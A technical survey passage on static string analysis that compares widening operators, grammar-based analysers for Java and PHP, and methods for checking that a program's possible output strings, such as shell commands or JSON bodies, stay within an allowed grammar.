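Søndergaard compares the operators on the earlier `aaa` loop, whose only real values are `aaa` and `aaaa`. Each state's number, from 0 to 4, is how many a's the automaton has read.

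| Operator | New automaton accepts | States that merge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartzis and Bultan, as restated by Søndergaard | `aaaa` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | one or more a's |
| Bartzis and Bultan, original definition | `aaa`, `aaaa` | 3, 4 | three or more a's |
| k-tails, k = 1 | `aaaa` | 0, 1, 2 | two or more a's |
| Arceri and colleagues, k = 1 | `aaa`, `aaaa` | 0, 1 | two or more a's |
| Arceri and colleagues, k = 2 | `aaa`, `aaaa` | none | `aaa` and `aaaa` |

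The second and last rows aren't in the survey but follow from the definitions. The survey ranks Bartzis and Bultan's operator last on this loop, but its restatement of the operator differs from the original in two ways. It lets only non-accepting states correspond through a shared string, whereas the original excludes only dead states. It also compares `aaa` with `aaaa` alone, whereas the original takes the union first. As originally defined, the operator does better here than either k-tails rule at k = 1.

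Taking the union first also matters for soundness. Without it, if k = 3 and the new automaton contains only `aaaa`, k-tails merges nothing and returns `aaaa`, so the analysis loses the string `aaa`. D'silva's procedure avoids this by ensuring that the new value already contains the old one. Arceri and colleagues build the union into their definition, so it is safe for any pair of values.

This loop doesn't need widening. The length test also intersects the value with the set of strings shorter than four characters, so after one pass the value is {aaa, aaaa} and a second pass adds nothing. An analysis gets the exact answer if it waits one pass before widening and first checks whether the value has stopped changing. Bartzis and Bultan make the number of passes before widening adjustable and report that waiting longer tends to give better results. *Twinning automata and regular expressions for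 string static analysis* delays widening until the automaton exceeds a chosen number of states, but leaves open how to choose that number automatically.

### The git loop, state by state

The first widening in the git fragment compares the automaton for `git add` with the 17-state automaton for zero or one file:

```
0 -g-> 1 -i-> 2 -t-> 3 -space-> 4 -a-> 5 -d-> 6 -d-> 7
7 -space-> 8 -s-> 9 -r-> 10 -c-> 11 -/-> 12 -name-> 13
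13 -name-> 13
13 -.-> 14 -j-> 15 -s-> 16
accepting: 7 and 16
```

A move labelled `name` reads one character permitted in a file name. Ideally, the analysis would merge only states 7 and 16, because the program can either stop or append another path both after `git add` and after a file path.

The k-tails rule looks only at the strings that lead to acceptance within k characters. For the states that matter, the shortest ones are:

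| State | Shortest strings that lead to acceptance | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `git add` | 7 |
| 7 | the empty string, then ` src/x.js` | 0, 9 |
| 8 | `src/x.js` | 8 |
| 9 | `rc/x.js` | 7 |
| 16 | the empty string | 0 |

At k = 7 or k = 8, the path of nine characters from state 7 is too long to count. States 7 and 16 both have only the empty string, as does the final state of the old automaton, so they merge. No other states do. The move that used to enter state 16 now leads back to state 7, and the result is

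```
git add( src/[a-z0-9_-]+\.js)*
```

Another pass through the loop body produces only strings already in this language, so the analysis stops. The language is exactly the set of commands the program can issue, and the only one outside the allowed grammar is the bare `git add`.

At k = 6, states 7 and 16 still merge, but `git add` has seven characters, so it no longer counts from state 0. States 8 and 9 also accept no string of six characters or fewer. All three match the old automaton's start state, so the start state merges with two states inside the file path. After reading `git add` and a space, the automaton returns to its start state and can read `git add` again. It also accepts `rc/x.js` on its own, which a shell would treat as the name of a program to run. The analysis is still sound, but it can no longer prove that the command starts with `git`.

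A larger k does no harm here. At k = 9, state 7 has a string that state 16 lacks, so no states merge on the first pass. On the second pass, the analysis closes the same loop and reaches the same language.

The right k depends on the lengths of the program's fixed strings, not on how complicated the loop is. If the text before the loop were twenty characters long, k = 8 would merge all twelve states that are more than eight characters from its end, and the automaton would lose the exact beginning of the command. D’silva's general condition is that k-tails finds an exact result with *n* states if k = 2*n* − 1 and the analysis has seen all the relevant strings up to length 4*n* − 2. The exact git automaton has 16 states, so this condition would set k to 31, over four times the value that suffices here.

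Bartzis and Bultan's original rule needs no k for this loop. State 7 corresponds to the end of the old automaton because `git add` leads to both, and state 16 corresponds to it because the empty string is the only string accepted from either. The rule therefore merges states 7 and 16 and no others.

The analysis loses more precision on harder loops, such as those in the malware sample that hides an instruction in scrambled strings. When Arceri and Mastroeni applied their automaton analysis to this sample, its loops picked characters from known strings at positions the analysis didn't know, and widening introduced cycles over those characters. The resulting automaton still shows that the text passed to `eval` may create an `ActiveXObject`, which the malware uses to open a shell, and that the text can't contain another explicit call to `eval`. This is useful for detecting malware, but it is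 far less informative than the exact instruction. Arceri and Mastroeni expect analysing some loop passes separately to remove many of the false possibilities.

### What automata cost

Many operations, including widening, can leave a state with two moves on the same character, so the analysis has to make the automaton deterministic again. In the worst case this turns *n* states into 2ⁿ. For example, an automaton that recognises the strings of a's and b's whose tenth character from the end is an a needs 11 states if a state may have several moves on one character, but 1,024 if it must be deterministic. Arceri and Mastroeni identify this conversion as the bottleneck in their library. Extracting all prefixes of a language takes linear time, but extracting all suffixes or all substrings can take exponential time. A `substring` call with unknown positions can therefore be slow to analyse, and the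 result is also imprecise.

The union or intersection of two automata with *m* and *n* states may have *m* × *n* states, so a program that passes a value through ten tests, each with a five-state pattern, could in principle enlarge its automaton by a factor of almost ten million. Real programs rarely come near this limit. Still, if widening is delayed to gain precision, every operation in the loop has to process larger automata.

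Unknown input also adds work to the analysis. If an automaton reads one character at a time, it represents "any string" as a state with a move back to itself for every character in the alphabet, and later operations must process all of those moves.

### Tarsis: automata that read whole strings

Tarsis, the domain introduced in *Twinning automata and regular expressions for string static analysis*, changes the alphabet. Its symbols are the string constants in the program and their substrings, plus a special symbol T for unknown text. One move can then read `git add` or an entire user input. After one pass, the git command needs five states instead of 17:

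```
0 -"git add"-> 1 -" src/"-> 2 -T-> 3 -".js"-> 4
accepting: 1 and 4
```

Tarsis uses the same widening rule as Arceri and colleagues, but k counts symbols. With k = 1 or k = 2, states 1 and 4 merge and the others stay separate. Replacing `git add` with a longer command wouldn't change this, because the command would still be a single symbol. The result is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of k.

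The Tarsis prototype analyses part of Java and was tested on four short programs, two of them modelled on real library code. The simple domains in this comparison are prefixes, suffixes, character inclusion and bricks, and all times were measured on one laptop.

| Program | Simple domains | Character automata | Tarsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring of a choice between constants | 10–13 ms | 10 ms | 34 ms |
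| `Repeat: ` loop with user input | 2–3 ms | 52,013 ms | 38 ms |
| List of names joined into one string | 78–190 ms | 226,769 ms | 299 ms |
| Counting occurrences of `th` | 28–29 ms | 4,235 ms | 39 ms |

On the list of names, Tarsis took about a third of a second and the character automata almost four minutes. Both correctly resolved every assertion in all four programs, while no simple domain did so for more than one. Tarsis was slower on the program without unknown input or a loop. Some automaton libraries let one transition cover a whole range of characters, which would presumably narrow the gap on the other three.

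Tarsis was also more precise on the `Repeat: ` loop. Its result kept the exclamation mark after each piece of user input, while widening on the character automaton merged the exclamation marks into the unknown text. Negrini and colleagues later built Tarsis into GoLiSA, an analyser for Go, and again found that it ran faster than standard automata.

For the git fragment, though, the new alphabet loses the result of the file name check. The program checks every file name against `[a-z0-9_-]+`, but Tarsis represents an unknown name as T, which stands for any text at all. The result is `git add` followed by any number of ` src/`T`.js` pieces. Like the wildcard expressions of Park and colleagues, it admits `git add src/x --all y.js`, even with the character-inclusion domain running alongside. An extra symbol for "one or more permitted characters" would keep the result of the check, but every operation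 would then need rules for how that symbol overlaps with T and with the program's constants. Character automata need no extra symbol, and the computation they require hardly matters on a fragment this small. An analysis can also avoid widening, as Christensen and colleagues do, by turning the program's string operations into a grammar and simplifying it once with the Mohri–Nederhof approximation.

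## Reading a grammar off the program's data flow

An assignment such as `cmd = cmd + ".js"` has the same form as a grammar rule, with a name on the left and the pieces that make up its value on the right. Read this way, the git fragment is already a grammar for its own output. Let C stand for the values of `cmd` at the top of the loop, P for the text added on each pass and F for a file name that has passed the test:

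```
C -> "git add"
C -> C P
P -> " src/" F ".js"
F -> [a-z0-9_-]+
```

The first rule comes from the line before the loop and the second from the loop body, so the loop becomes a rule that refers to itself. These rules add text only at the right-hand end of the command. Such a grammar always generates a regular language, and a standard construction converts this one to the automaton for `git add( src/[a-z0-9_-]+\.js)*`. Widening also reached this exact result with k = 7 or k = 8, but this method requires no choice of k and never steps through the loop.

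Grammars that grow at both ends take more work, and so do string operations other than concatenation.

### From Java code to a grammar

The Java String Analyzer, which Christensen and colleagues built for the full Java language, first reduces a program to a *flow graph*. The nodes are string values and operations, and the edges connect each place that produces a string to the places that use it. Everything else about the program disappears, including its conditions and the number of times each loop runs. Each node then becomes a grammar symbol with its own rules:

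| Node | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a string | a constant, or an integer converted to text | X → a regular language |
| Meeting point | a variable that two branches may set | X → Y, once for each incoming value |
| Concatenation | `a + b` | X → Y Z |
| Operation on one string | `trim` | X → op(Y) |
| Operation on two strings | `insert` | X → op(Y, Z) |

The rules in the last two rows are *operation productions*, which ordinary context-free grammars don't have. Keeping an operation in the grammar lets the tool decide later how precisely to treat it.

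Building the flow graph is much harder than turning it into rules. Java programs often assemble text in a `StringBuffer`, which they can change in place:

```
StringBuffer a = new StringBuffer("git add");
StringBuffer b = a;
b.append(" src/app.js");
```

Both variables refer to the same buffer, so the command in `a` now includes the file, although the last line mentions only `b`. According to the tool's documentation from BRICS, the research centre in Aarhus that published it, the front end handles this by comparing variables pair by pair. If two variables certainly share a buffer, an operation on one replaces the old value of the other. If they only might share it, the graph keeps both the old and new values. Once a buffer escapes to code outside the analysis, which could change it in any way, the tool treats its content as "any string".

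Method calls cost precision, because the tool analyses each method once for all its callers. The same policy applied to JavaScript would handle this program badly:

```
function build(verb, file) { return verb + " " + file; }
run(build("git add", "src/app.js"));
run(build("rm", "tmp.log"));
```

If all calls to `build` share one set of rules, the verb can be `git add` or `rm` and the file can be either of the two names. The grammar therefore generates `rm src/app.js`, a command that deletes a source file, even though the program never issues it. Giving each call its own copy of the rules would avoid this but make the grammar larger.

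### Operations inside a loop

Before simplifying the grammar, the tool has to remove operation productions from *cycles*, meaning chains of rules that lead from a symbol back to itself. Suppose the body of the git loop also trims spaces from both ends of the command:

```
cmd = (cmd + " src/" + f + ".js").trim();
```

The `trim` call doesn't change the command, which never starts or ends with a space. But the input of `trim` now depends on its own earlier output, so there is no finished set of strings to apply it to. The tool finds which characters can occur in the values on the cycle and replaces the `trim` rule with "any sequence of these characters". For `cmd`, the result is as imprecise as the character-set domain's and includes `rm -rf /`.

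If the program trims the command once, after the loop, no cycle passes through `trim`. The tool can then analyze the loop first and apply `trim` to the resulting automaton, which is far more precise. So whether a program passes the check can depend on whether a harmless call like `trim` comes inside the loop or after it.

### Dropping the stack

What remains are rules that may add text at both ends. Christensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grammar that a tiny recursive method could produce, in which the plus sign is an ordinary character:

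```
S -> T S
S -> a
T -> S +
```

The grammar generates `a`, `a+a`, `a+a+a` and so on. Following such rules takes a stack, which a finite automaton doesn't have. Producing an S can mean starting a T, which starts with another S, and the stack records which rule to return to when the inner S is complete.

The solution comes from speech recognition. *Regular Approximation of Context-Free Grammars through Transformation* (Mohri and Nederhof, 2001) presents a way to rewrite the grammar so that its strings can be recognized without a stack. Once a symbol is complete, the rewritten grammar may continue from any place where that symbol occurs, not only the place the derivation came from. Since the correct place is always included, the new grammar keeps every string of the original, but it may also add others.

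For each symbol caught up in the recursion, the transformation adds a partner, marked with a prime, for the text that may follow once the symbol is complete. Leaving out one rule that does nothing, the example becomes:

```
S  -> T            an S may start with a T
S  -> a S'         after this a, an S is complete
T  -> S            a T starts with an S
S' -> + T'         if that S began a T, the plus completes the T
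T' -> S            a complete T leads on to another S
S' -> (nothing)    the string may end after a complete S
```

Every rule now has at most one symbol left to expand, at its right-hand end, so a finite automaton can recognize the grammar's language. The result is `a(\+a)*`, an `a` followed by any number of `+a` pairs, which is exactly the original language.

The Java tool departs from the original algorithm in the last rule. Mohri and Nederhof's grammars have one fixed start symbol, but a program can have many sinks, and each needs its own language. Christensen and colleagues therefore let a string end after a complete symbol only if that symbol corresponds to a sink or some other part of the grammar uses it. Letting a string end after any complete symbol would also cover every sink, but it would add `T' -> (nothing)`. That rule would allow `a+`, which the program never produces and a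 grammar of arithmetic expressions would reject because of the dangling plus. The restriction wouldn't help if the program also sent the value of T to a sink, because `T' -> (nothing)` would then be added anyway, and the analysis would allow `a+` at the first sink as well.

On other grammars the approximation loses precision, because without a stack it can't count. The paper's stress test is a deliberately convoluted program that prints expressions like `(((8*7)*6)+5)`. The computed language allows any number of opening brackets, then an integer, then any number of groups made up of an operator, an integer and a closing bracket. The brackets no longer have to balance, and the operators can come in any order, although the real program prints all its multiplications first. The order is lost because the program calls one method with `*` and again with `+`, and the tool merges the calls, as in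 the `build` example. A stack would not prevent this. Eğecioğlu's *Strongly Regular Grammars and Regular Approximation of Context-Free Languages* derives tighter approximations from the same transformation, one of them by looking one symbol ahead.

### Automata for the sinks only

A program may contain thousands of string expressions, but a checker needs the languages of only a few. The Java tool stores the simplified grammar as a *multi-level automaton*, in which a move can refer to a lower-level automaton instead of a character. It expands these references only for the sinks and saves each expansion in case another sink needs it.

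Every step from the flow graph to the multi-level automaton takes linear time. Expanding that automaton copies its shared parts, which can make it exponentially larger, and making the result deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. Christensen and colleagues saw no such growth in their benchmarks, but extraction was still the slower step on one 169-line program. The tool built the multi-level automaton in less than a second, then took nearly six more seconds to extract automata for three sinks.

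Besides the database programs, they tested eight web applications that insert strings into page templates. The largest had 3,764 lines and 279 sinks, and analyzing it took 86 seconds and 107 megabytes of memory on a 1 GHz Pentium III. All eight results were precise enough for the checks, which covered simple properties such as the syntax of web addresses and numbers. Six other programs used strings to choose which Java class to load. In simple cases the tool found the exact class names, but it failed on some strings that came from outside the program.

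### Keeping the context-free grammar

Minamide (2005), in *Static Approximation of Dynamically Generated Web Pages*, adapted the method to PHP and left out the Mohri–Nederhof step. His first example is a loop that wraps a string in zeros and ones (PHP joins strings with a dot):

```
for ($i = 0; $i < $n; $i++)
    $x = "0" . $x . "1";
echo $x;
```

The user supplies a description of the program's input, here that `$x` starts as `abc` or `xyz`. The assignments then give three rules:

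```
X -> abc
X -> xyz
X -> 0 X 1
```

The grammar produces only strings with as many ones as zeros. The Java tool's approximation would turn it into `0*(abc|xyz)1*`, which allows the counts to differ. This would also matter for a program that wraps a shell command in nested parentheses, because the approximation would allow unbalanced ones.

String operations still have to go, and for this Minamide uses *transducers*. A transducer is a finite automaton with output: each move reads a character and emits a string, which may be empty. Suppose the program prints `str_replace("00", "0", $x)`, which replaces each pair of zeros with a single one. In this transducer for the call, A stands for any character except 0, and the text after the slash is the output:

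```
0 -A/A-> 0           copy other characters
0 -0/(nothing)-> 1   hold back a zero
1 -0/0-> 0           a second zero: emit one for the pair
1 -A/0A-> 0          no second zero: emit the one held back, then A
0 -0/0-> 2           a single zero at the very end
accepting: 0 and 2
```

State 0 has two moves for a zero, and the correct one depends on whether the string is about to end. The machine can try both, because only a run that reads the whole input and stops in an accepting state counts. On the input `00abc11`, the output is `0abc11`.

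An algorithm can apply a transducer to a whole context-free grammar at once, and the result is always another context-free grammar. For the wrapped string it is:

```
S -> abc | xyz | X 1
X -> 0abc | 0xyz | 0 S 1
```

The strings of S have half as many zeros as ones, rounded up, which is exactly what the program prints. No finite automaton could check this relation between the two counts.

Minamide gives two conditions under which the translation into a context-free grammar loses nothing:

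- Each string operation turns every context-free language into another context-free language.
- No string operation lies on a cycle.

The guarantee covers only the step from the grammar with operations to the grammar without them. That step doesn't restore the conditions and loop counts that the first grammar left out.

Most of PHP's string functions satisfy the first condition. Of the 38 that Minamide classified, 11 replace each character with a fixed string, as `htmlspecialchars` does when it turns `<` into `&lt;`. Another 20 are transducers, and reversing a string also keeps a language context-free. The analyser approximates the rest. For example, it returns all strings of 32 hexadecimal digits for the hash function `md5`. Replacement with regular expressions can produce a language that isn't context-free, so the analyser approximates it with several transducers in a row.

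When an operation lies on a cycle, Minamide falls back on the same character-set approximation as the Java tool. He found only one such case in six public PHP programs, a loop in the bulletin board tagit that applied a list of replacements to the same variable. He commented out the loop before taking the measurements below on a 2.4 GHz machine.

| Program | Lines | Grammar rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
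| timeclock | 462 | 1,233 | 0.15 s |
| webchess | 2,224 | 450 | 0.36 s |
| schoolmate | 8,085 | 9,505 | 40 s |
| tagit | 890 | 6,961,180 | 4,933 s |

Tagit is one of the shorter programs, but analyzing it took well over an hour. It converts forum markup to HTML with 17 replacements in a row, and each can multiply the size of the grammar, so the grammar can grow exponentially with the number of replacements. This would add little to the analysis time for a script that escapes a file name with two or three calls to `replace`, but much more for one with a long table of substitutions.

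The analysis also found a security hole in tagit. The program carefully cleans a variable called `$tagitname`, but its other files use `$tagitnames`.

### What the missing control flow costs

Neither tool forgets the order of assignments altogether. Consider a program that changes its mind:

```
let cmd = "rm -rf build";
cmd = "git status";
run(cmd);
```

The second assignment overwrites the first string, so no edge leads from that string to `run`, and the possible-output language contains only `git status`. Minamide gets the same effect by giving the variable a new name at each assignment.

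Tests are another matter. A parser-like reading of assignments has no place for the condition of an `if`, and Minamide reports a false alarm that follows from this:

```
if ($x != 0) echo '<b> nonzero';
if ($x == 0) echo '<b> zero';
echo '</b>';
```

Exactly one of the first two lines prints an opening tag, but the grammar also allows both or neither. An abstract interpreter, which follows the program step by step, would raise the same alarm if it joined its descriptions after each `if`, because joining them discards the record of which branch ran.

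For the git fragment, the test on the file name is crucial. If the analysis ignores it, F stands for any string, and the result admits `git add src/x; rm -rf src/y.js`. Later versions of both tools recover such tests. *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities* (Wassermann and Su, 2007) extends Minamide's analyser to handle a branch on a regular-expression test as the automaton domain does, by intersecting the grammar with the pattern or its complement. In a news management program, the extended analyser found a user number that the code had checked against `[0-9]+` without anchors, so text containing a command to delete the table of user accounts could pass.

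According to the BRICS class index, later releases of the Java tool turn the conditions of `if` and `switch` statements into *assertions*, operations that keep only the strings satisfying the condition. An assertion is reliable only if the variables involved haven't changed since the test, according to BRICS's *Class AssertStatement*. An assertion on a cycle would trigger the character-set approximation, so the tool drops the assertion and passes the value through unfiltered.

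Under this rule, the tool would keep the test on `f` in the git fragment, because file names don't depend on `cmd` and so the test isn't on a cycle. The length test in the earlier `aaa` loop applies to the string the loop builds, so the tool would drop it and return strings of three or more a's instead of just `aaa` and `aaaa`.

In exchange, the grammar approach needs no widening operator. Christensen and colleagues considered abstract interpretation with regular languages but concluded that the main difficulty would be finding a sensible way to generalise from the first few passes. The grammar already describes all the passes, so the Mohri–Nederhof step can directly produce a regular language that covers them. Like the automaton domain, the grammar approach doesn't relate two uses of the same value, so it still allows `cp a b.bak` for the earlier backup command.

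A direct comparison suggests that a good widening heuristic can make up most of the difference. In *A Practical String Analyzer by the Widening Approach*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2006) built an abstract interpreter for strings and found it as precise as the Java String Analyzer in most cases. Their approach also made it easier to handle strings stored in objects and to analyse each call to a method separately.

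### On larger programs

Wassermann and Su ran their extended analyser on five PHP applications. One with 905 lines took less than half a second. String analysis alone took three hours and 40 minutes on the largest, which had 132,850 lines, and they had to supply file names for two statements that load further code. A news system with under 8,000 lines took nearly as long, even though they had removed two sections of code with the same kind of chained replacements as tagit. For data that users control directly, the analyser reported 19 real vulnerabilities and five false alarms. Two of the false alarms came from a test that combined a pattern with PHP's automatic conversion of strings to true or false, which the analyser didn't model.

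The Java tool did much worse on large programs. In *Experiments with String Analysis* (2019), Vorobyov, Zhao and colleagues at Oracle Labs compared it with their own analyser, which starts from a similar flow graph but only propagates constants, without computing regular languages. They ran both on 17 Java programs of 20,000 to 700,000 lines to find the names of classes that the programs load. The Java String Analyzer finished only five, in over 17 minutes. The Oracle tool finished all 17 in about two seconds, with similar precision on the five programs that both finished.

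Class names are easy to resolve because many of them are constants somewhere in the program. When the Oracle tool had to resolve all of the more than 156,000 string arguments in the 17 programs, it still took less than four minutes, but it fully resolved only 18%. For a command that includes a file name from outside the program, constant propagation can at best recover the fixed text at the start and leave the file name unknown.

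The study's small test programs are better evidence of whether a tool suits a gate. Vorobyov and colleagues took 303 of them from the Java tool's own test suite and compared each computed set with the strings the program produced. The Java tool got the set exactly right in 32% of cases and the Oracle tool in 15%. Both sometimes left out real strings, in categories that add up to 6% of cases for the Java tool and 24% for the Oracle tool. In a gate, each omitted string is a command that could run unchecked. One likely cause is that the Oracle tool doesn't track which variables share a buffer, so it could miss the file name in the `StringBuffer` example.

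*String Analysis for Java and Android Applications* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2015) presents Violist, which tries to keep the generality and remove the bottlenecks. Violist summarizes each method with placeholders for the arguments and fills them in separately at each call, so it would not confuse the two uses of `build`. It also represents loops explicitly and handles them in an interchangeable second stage. Li and colleagues built two versions of that stage. One unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, which for the git fragment would be sound only if no run had more files than that number. The other uses automata with widening.

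They measured precision as the share of computed strings that were real:

| Test | Violist, unrolling | Violist, automata | Java String Analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 cases with loops, branches and calls | 70% | 64% | 7% |
| 80 cases of basic string operations | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| Real applications | 86% (five) | 86% (five) | 68% (two) |

The Java tool did better on the basic operations because it uses branch conditions, which Violist ignores. All the tools found every real string, but the experiment was set up to ensure this. Li and colleagues first looked at the true strings, then chose the smallest number of loop passes, or the shortest maximum length, that covered them all. A gate has no such list, so the unrolling column overstates how well that version would work in one.

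The speed difference is less open to doubt. On an online bookstore, the Java tool took just over two hours, while Violist with automata took about three and a half minutes. On three Android apps, the Java tool ran out of memory. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is its front end, which compares variables in pairs. An Android app commonly has more than 100,000 variables, and 100,000 variables make about five billion pairs.

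A fifty-line agent script is much closer in size to the 2003 benchmarks than to these applications, unless the analysis also has to cover the libraries it calls. JavaScript strings can't change in place either, so for a script like the git fragment, the front end would have to track sharing only for arrays and objects that hold pieces of a command. But the tools only analyze Java and PHP, and none of these experiments checked shell commands or code written by agents. The latest release listed on Aarhus University's *Java String Analyzer* page is from November 2009.

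## Testing the result against the allowed grammar

Once an analysis has computed the possible-output language *L* for a sink, the checker must check whether *L* contains any string outside *G*, the language of the allowed grammar. If both languages are regular, this is a routine calculation. If the allowed strings can contain nested structures, as JSON does, there may be no algorithm that decides every case, and the checker needs methods that work on a useful share of programs.

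### Two regular languages

The algorithm searches for a string that the output automaton accepts and the grammar rejects:

1. Build a deterministic automaton for the grammar, with a dead state for strings that can no longer become valid. Then swap the accepting and non-accepting states. The result, called the *complement*, accepts exactly the strings outside *G*.
2. Run the complement and the output automaton side by side on the same characters. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair of states, and a pair accepts if both its members do.
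3. Search outward from the starting pair. If the search reaches no accepting pair, *L* ⊆ *G*. Otherwise, the characters along the path spell out a witness.

For the git fragment, *L* is `git add( src/[a-z0-9_-]+\.js)*` and *G* is the same pattern with `+` at the end:

| Text read so far | Output automaton | Complement of the grammar | Witness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git` | rejects | accepts | no |
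| `git add` | accepts | accepts | yes |
| `git add src/a` | rejects | accepts | no |
| `git add src/a.js` | accepts | rejects | no |

The output automaton has 16 states and the complement has 18, so there are 288 possible pairs. The search reaches only 17 of them. One of the 17 is an accepting pair, and only the string `git add` leads to it, so the bare command is the only witness.

This is the real error that occurs when `files` is empty. Testing `files.length` fixes it but can leave the same witness as a false alarm. An analysis could avoid the false alarm by tracking the length as a number and analysing the first pass separately. It would then know that the program can't leave the loop before that pass. A simpler solution is to change the program so that it tests the command itself:

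```
if (cmd === "git add") throw Error();
run(cmd);
```

An automaton domain can use this test directly. It removes one string from *L*, and what remains is exactly *G*.

A breadth-first search returns the shortest witness, which isn't always the most informative. The product of fast domains described the command as `git add[a-z0-9_./ -]*`, whose shortest witness is also the bare `git add`. To check for other violations, the checker can temporarily add `git add` to the grammar and repeat the test. The exact language then passes, but the looser description still fails with strings such as `git add-`.

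A witness can also be a page the program can't produce, even though the program has the flaw it points to. Minamide describes a PHP program that prints a visitor's input twice without cleaning it. His analyser returned a page with one `<script>` tag as the witness. Because the input is always doubled, the program can't produce that page, but it can produce one with two such tags, which is just as dangerous.

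The test usually takes little computation. Only the grammar's automaton has to be deterministic, and a checker can prepare it once and reuse it for every program.

### When strings can nest

Whether an algorithm can always decide inclusion depends on which side is context-free:

| Possible-output language | Allowed grammar | Always decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Regular | yes |
| Context-free | Regular | yes |
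| Regular | Deterministic context-free | yes |
| Regular | Any context-free | no |
| Context-free | Context-free, even if deterministic | no |

A context-free language is *deterministic* if a parser with a stack can read its strings from left to right without guessing. JSON is one example. The problem in the fourth row is undecidable because the set of all strings is regular, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar allows every string.

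When the output grammar is context-free and the allowed grammar is regular, Minamide's analyser again uses the complement. For each symbol of the output grammar, the algorithm records the pairs of automaton states that the symbol connects, meaning that some string generated by the symbol takes the automaton from the first state to the second. If Y connects *p* to *r* and Z connects *r* to *q*, then the rule X → Y Z means that X connects *p* to *q*. There are finitely many pairs to record for each symbol, so the algorithm eventually stops finding new ones.

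The git grammar had the rules C → `git add` and C → C P, where P is one more file path. The grammar automaton is in state 7 after `git add` and in state 16 after a complete path. P connects 7 to 16 and 16 to itself, so C connects the start state to both 7 and 16. State 7 is accepting in the complement, so the witness is the same as before, `git add` with no path.

The worst-case time grows with *m*³*n*³, where *m* is the number of symbols in the output grammar and *n* is the number of automaton states, so doubling the number of states can make the test take eight times as long.

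Even in the undecidable cases, a checker can find violations by generating strings from *L* one at a time and parsing each with the allowed grammar. If *L* contains a string the grammar doesn't allow, the checker will eventually find it. But if there is no such string and *L* is infinite, the search never ends, so this method alone can't confirm that a program emits only allowed strings.

### A request with nested JSON

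This program asks a file service to create folders inside one another:

```
let body = "null";
for (const d of dirs) {
  if (!/^[a-z]+$/.test(d)) throw Error();
  body = '{"name":"' + d + '","child":' + body + '}';
}
post(body);
```

If `dirs` contains `lib` and then `src`, the request body is `{"name":"src","child":{"name":"lib","child":null}}`. The assignments give a context-free grammar:

```
B -> null
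B -> {"name":" D ","child": B }
D -> [a-z]+
```

If the allowed grammar is JSON's, both it and the grammar of the program's output are context-free. A regular approximation of the output wouldn't help, because it would include strings with a missing brace.

Minamide faced the same problem with HTML, where tags nest. He observed that most PHP programs fill in table-like pages, which nest only to a limited depth. If the depth is at most *i*, the permitted pages form a regular language, and the test becomes decidable. For the folder requests, the first few of these limited grammars would be:

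```
V0 -> null
V1 -> null | {"name":" D ","child": V0 }
V2 -> null | {"name":" D ","child": V1 }
```

The checker tries each depth in turn until the program passes. Minamide implemented a simplified version that checks only whether opening and closing tags match. He first had to correct 63 tag errors in five programs, after which they passed at these depths:

| Program | Depth | Time to compute the output grammar | Time to check tags |
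|---|---|---|---|
| phpwims | 9 | 0.13 s | 64 s |
| webchess | 9 | 0.36 s | 123 s |
| faqforge | 10 | 0.16 s | 46 s |
| timeclock | 14 | 0.15 s | 146 s |
| schoolmate | 17 | 40 s | 7,581 s |

The check takes much longer than the analysis because the automaton has to track which tags are open. JSON has only two kinds of bracket, but they allow 63 possible sequences of open brackets up to depth 5 and 262,143 up to depth 17.

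The folder program would fail this test at every depth, because its list can have any length and there is always a witness one level deeper. Limiting `dirs.length` to five wouldn't help, because the output grammar doesn't record how often the loop runs. Minamide excluded the bulletin board tagit for a similar reason, since its visitors can nest markup to any depth. A program that puts a list of names into a fixed template such as `{"paths":[…]}` would pass at depth 2.

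*Abstract Parsing* (Doh, Kim and Schmidt, 2009) combines the program analysis with an LR parser, a kind common in compilers. An LR parser reads text from left to right and keeps the unfinished parts on a stack. When it has read all the parts of a construct, it replaces them with a single symbol. The text `{"name":"src","child":` isn't valid JSON, but reading it leaves the stack with an open object that needs a value. Abstract parsing describes a string by this effect on the parser instead of by its characters.

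In simplified form, the analysis of the folder program goes like this:

1. Before the loop, `body` is `null`. Wherever the parser expects a value, this text supplies one complete value.
2. In the loop, the text before `body` opens an object and leaves the parser expecting a value. By step 1, `body` supplies it. The closing brace then completes the object, which is itself one complete value.
3. The new `body` has the same effect as the old one, so the analysis of the loop stops.

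Every request is therefore valid JSON, no matter how many folders it contains. Without the check on `d`, a folder name could contain a quotation mark that ends the JSON string early, and the text around `body` would no longer have a predictable effect.

Abstract parsing doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because it can reject programs whose output is always valid. One example is a program that builds nested lists with two separate loops:

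```
let s = "";
for (const d of dirs) s += "[";
s += "1";
for (const d of dirs) s += "]";
```

The brackets always balance because both loops run over the same list. But after the first loop the stack may hold any number of open brackets, and the analysis doesn't record that the second loop will close exactly that many. The grammar from the assignments doesn't record this either, so it generates any number of opening brackets, then a 1, then any number of closing brackets.

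### Searching for a witness with a solver

All these methods can return witnesses that the program can't produce. A *string constraint solver* can rule some of them out because it works with equations between unknown strings. The backup command from the discussion of automata used the same name twice, but the automaton also allowed `cp a b.bak`. A solver can check whether that command is possible:

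```
cmd = "cp " + f + " " + f + ".bak"
cmd = "cp a b.bak"
```

There is no solution, because `f` would have to be both `a` and `b`. To test a whole grammar, the checker replaces the second line with the condition that `cmd` is not in *G*. If the solver finds a solution, it returns values for both `f` and `cmd`. Running the program on that input shows whether the violation is real.

HAMPI, a solver from 2009, searched for strings of a fixed length. There are only finitely many strings of a given length, so it could accept context-free grammars without running into undecidability. But a bounded search that finds nothing proves only that no witness exists within the bound. The author of an untrusted program could take advantage of this:

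```
if (f.length > 100) cmd += "; rm -rf src";
```

A search limited to commands of 80 characters would miss the deletion.

*Path- and Index-sensitive String Analysis Based on Monadic Second-order Logic* (Tateishi, Pistoia and Tripp, 2011) avoids a length limit by translating programs into a logic that describes finite strings of any length. An automatic prover then either shows that no forbidden string is possible or returns a counterexample. The logic can refer to positions in a string, so the analysis can show that a method is safe if it cuts its input off just before the first `<`. On eight programs, it found 128 methods that made untrusted text safe, compared with 71 for an earlier grammar-based analysis. But the encoding can't express that two strings are equal. It describes the two halves of `v + v` separately, so it would also allow `cp a b.bak`.

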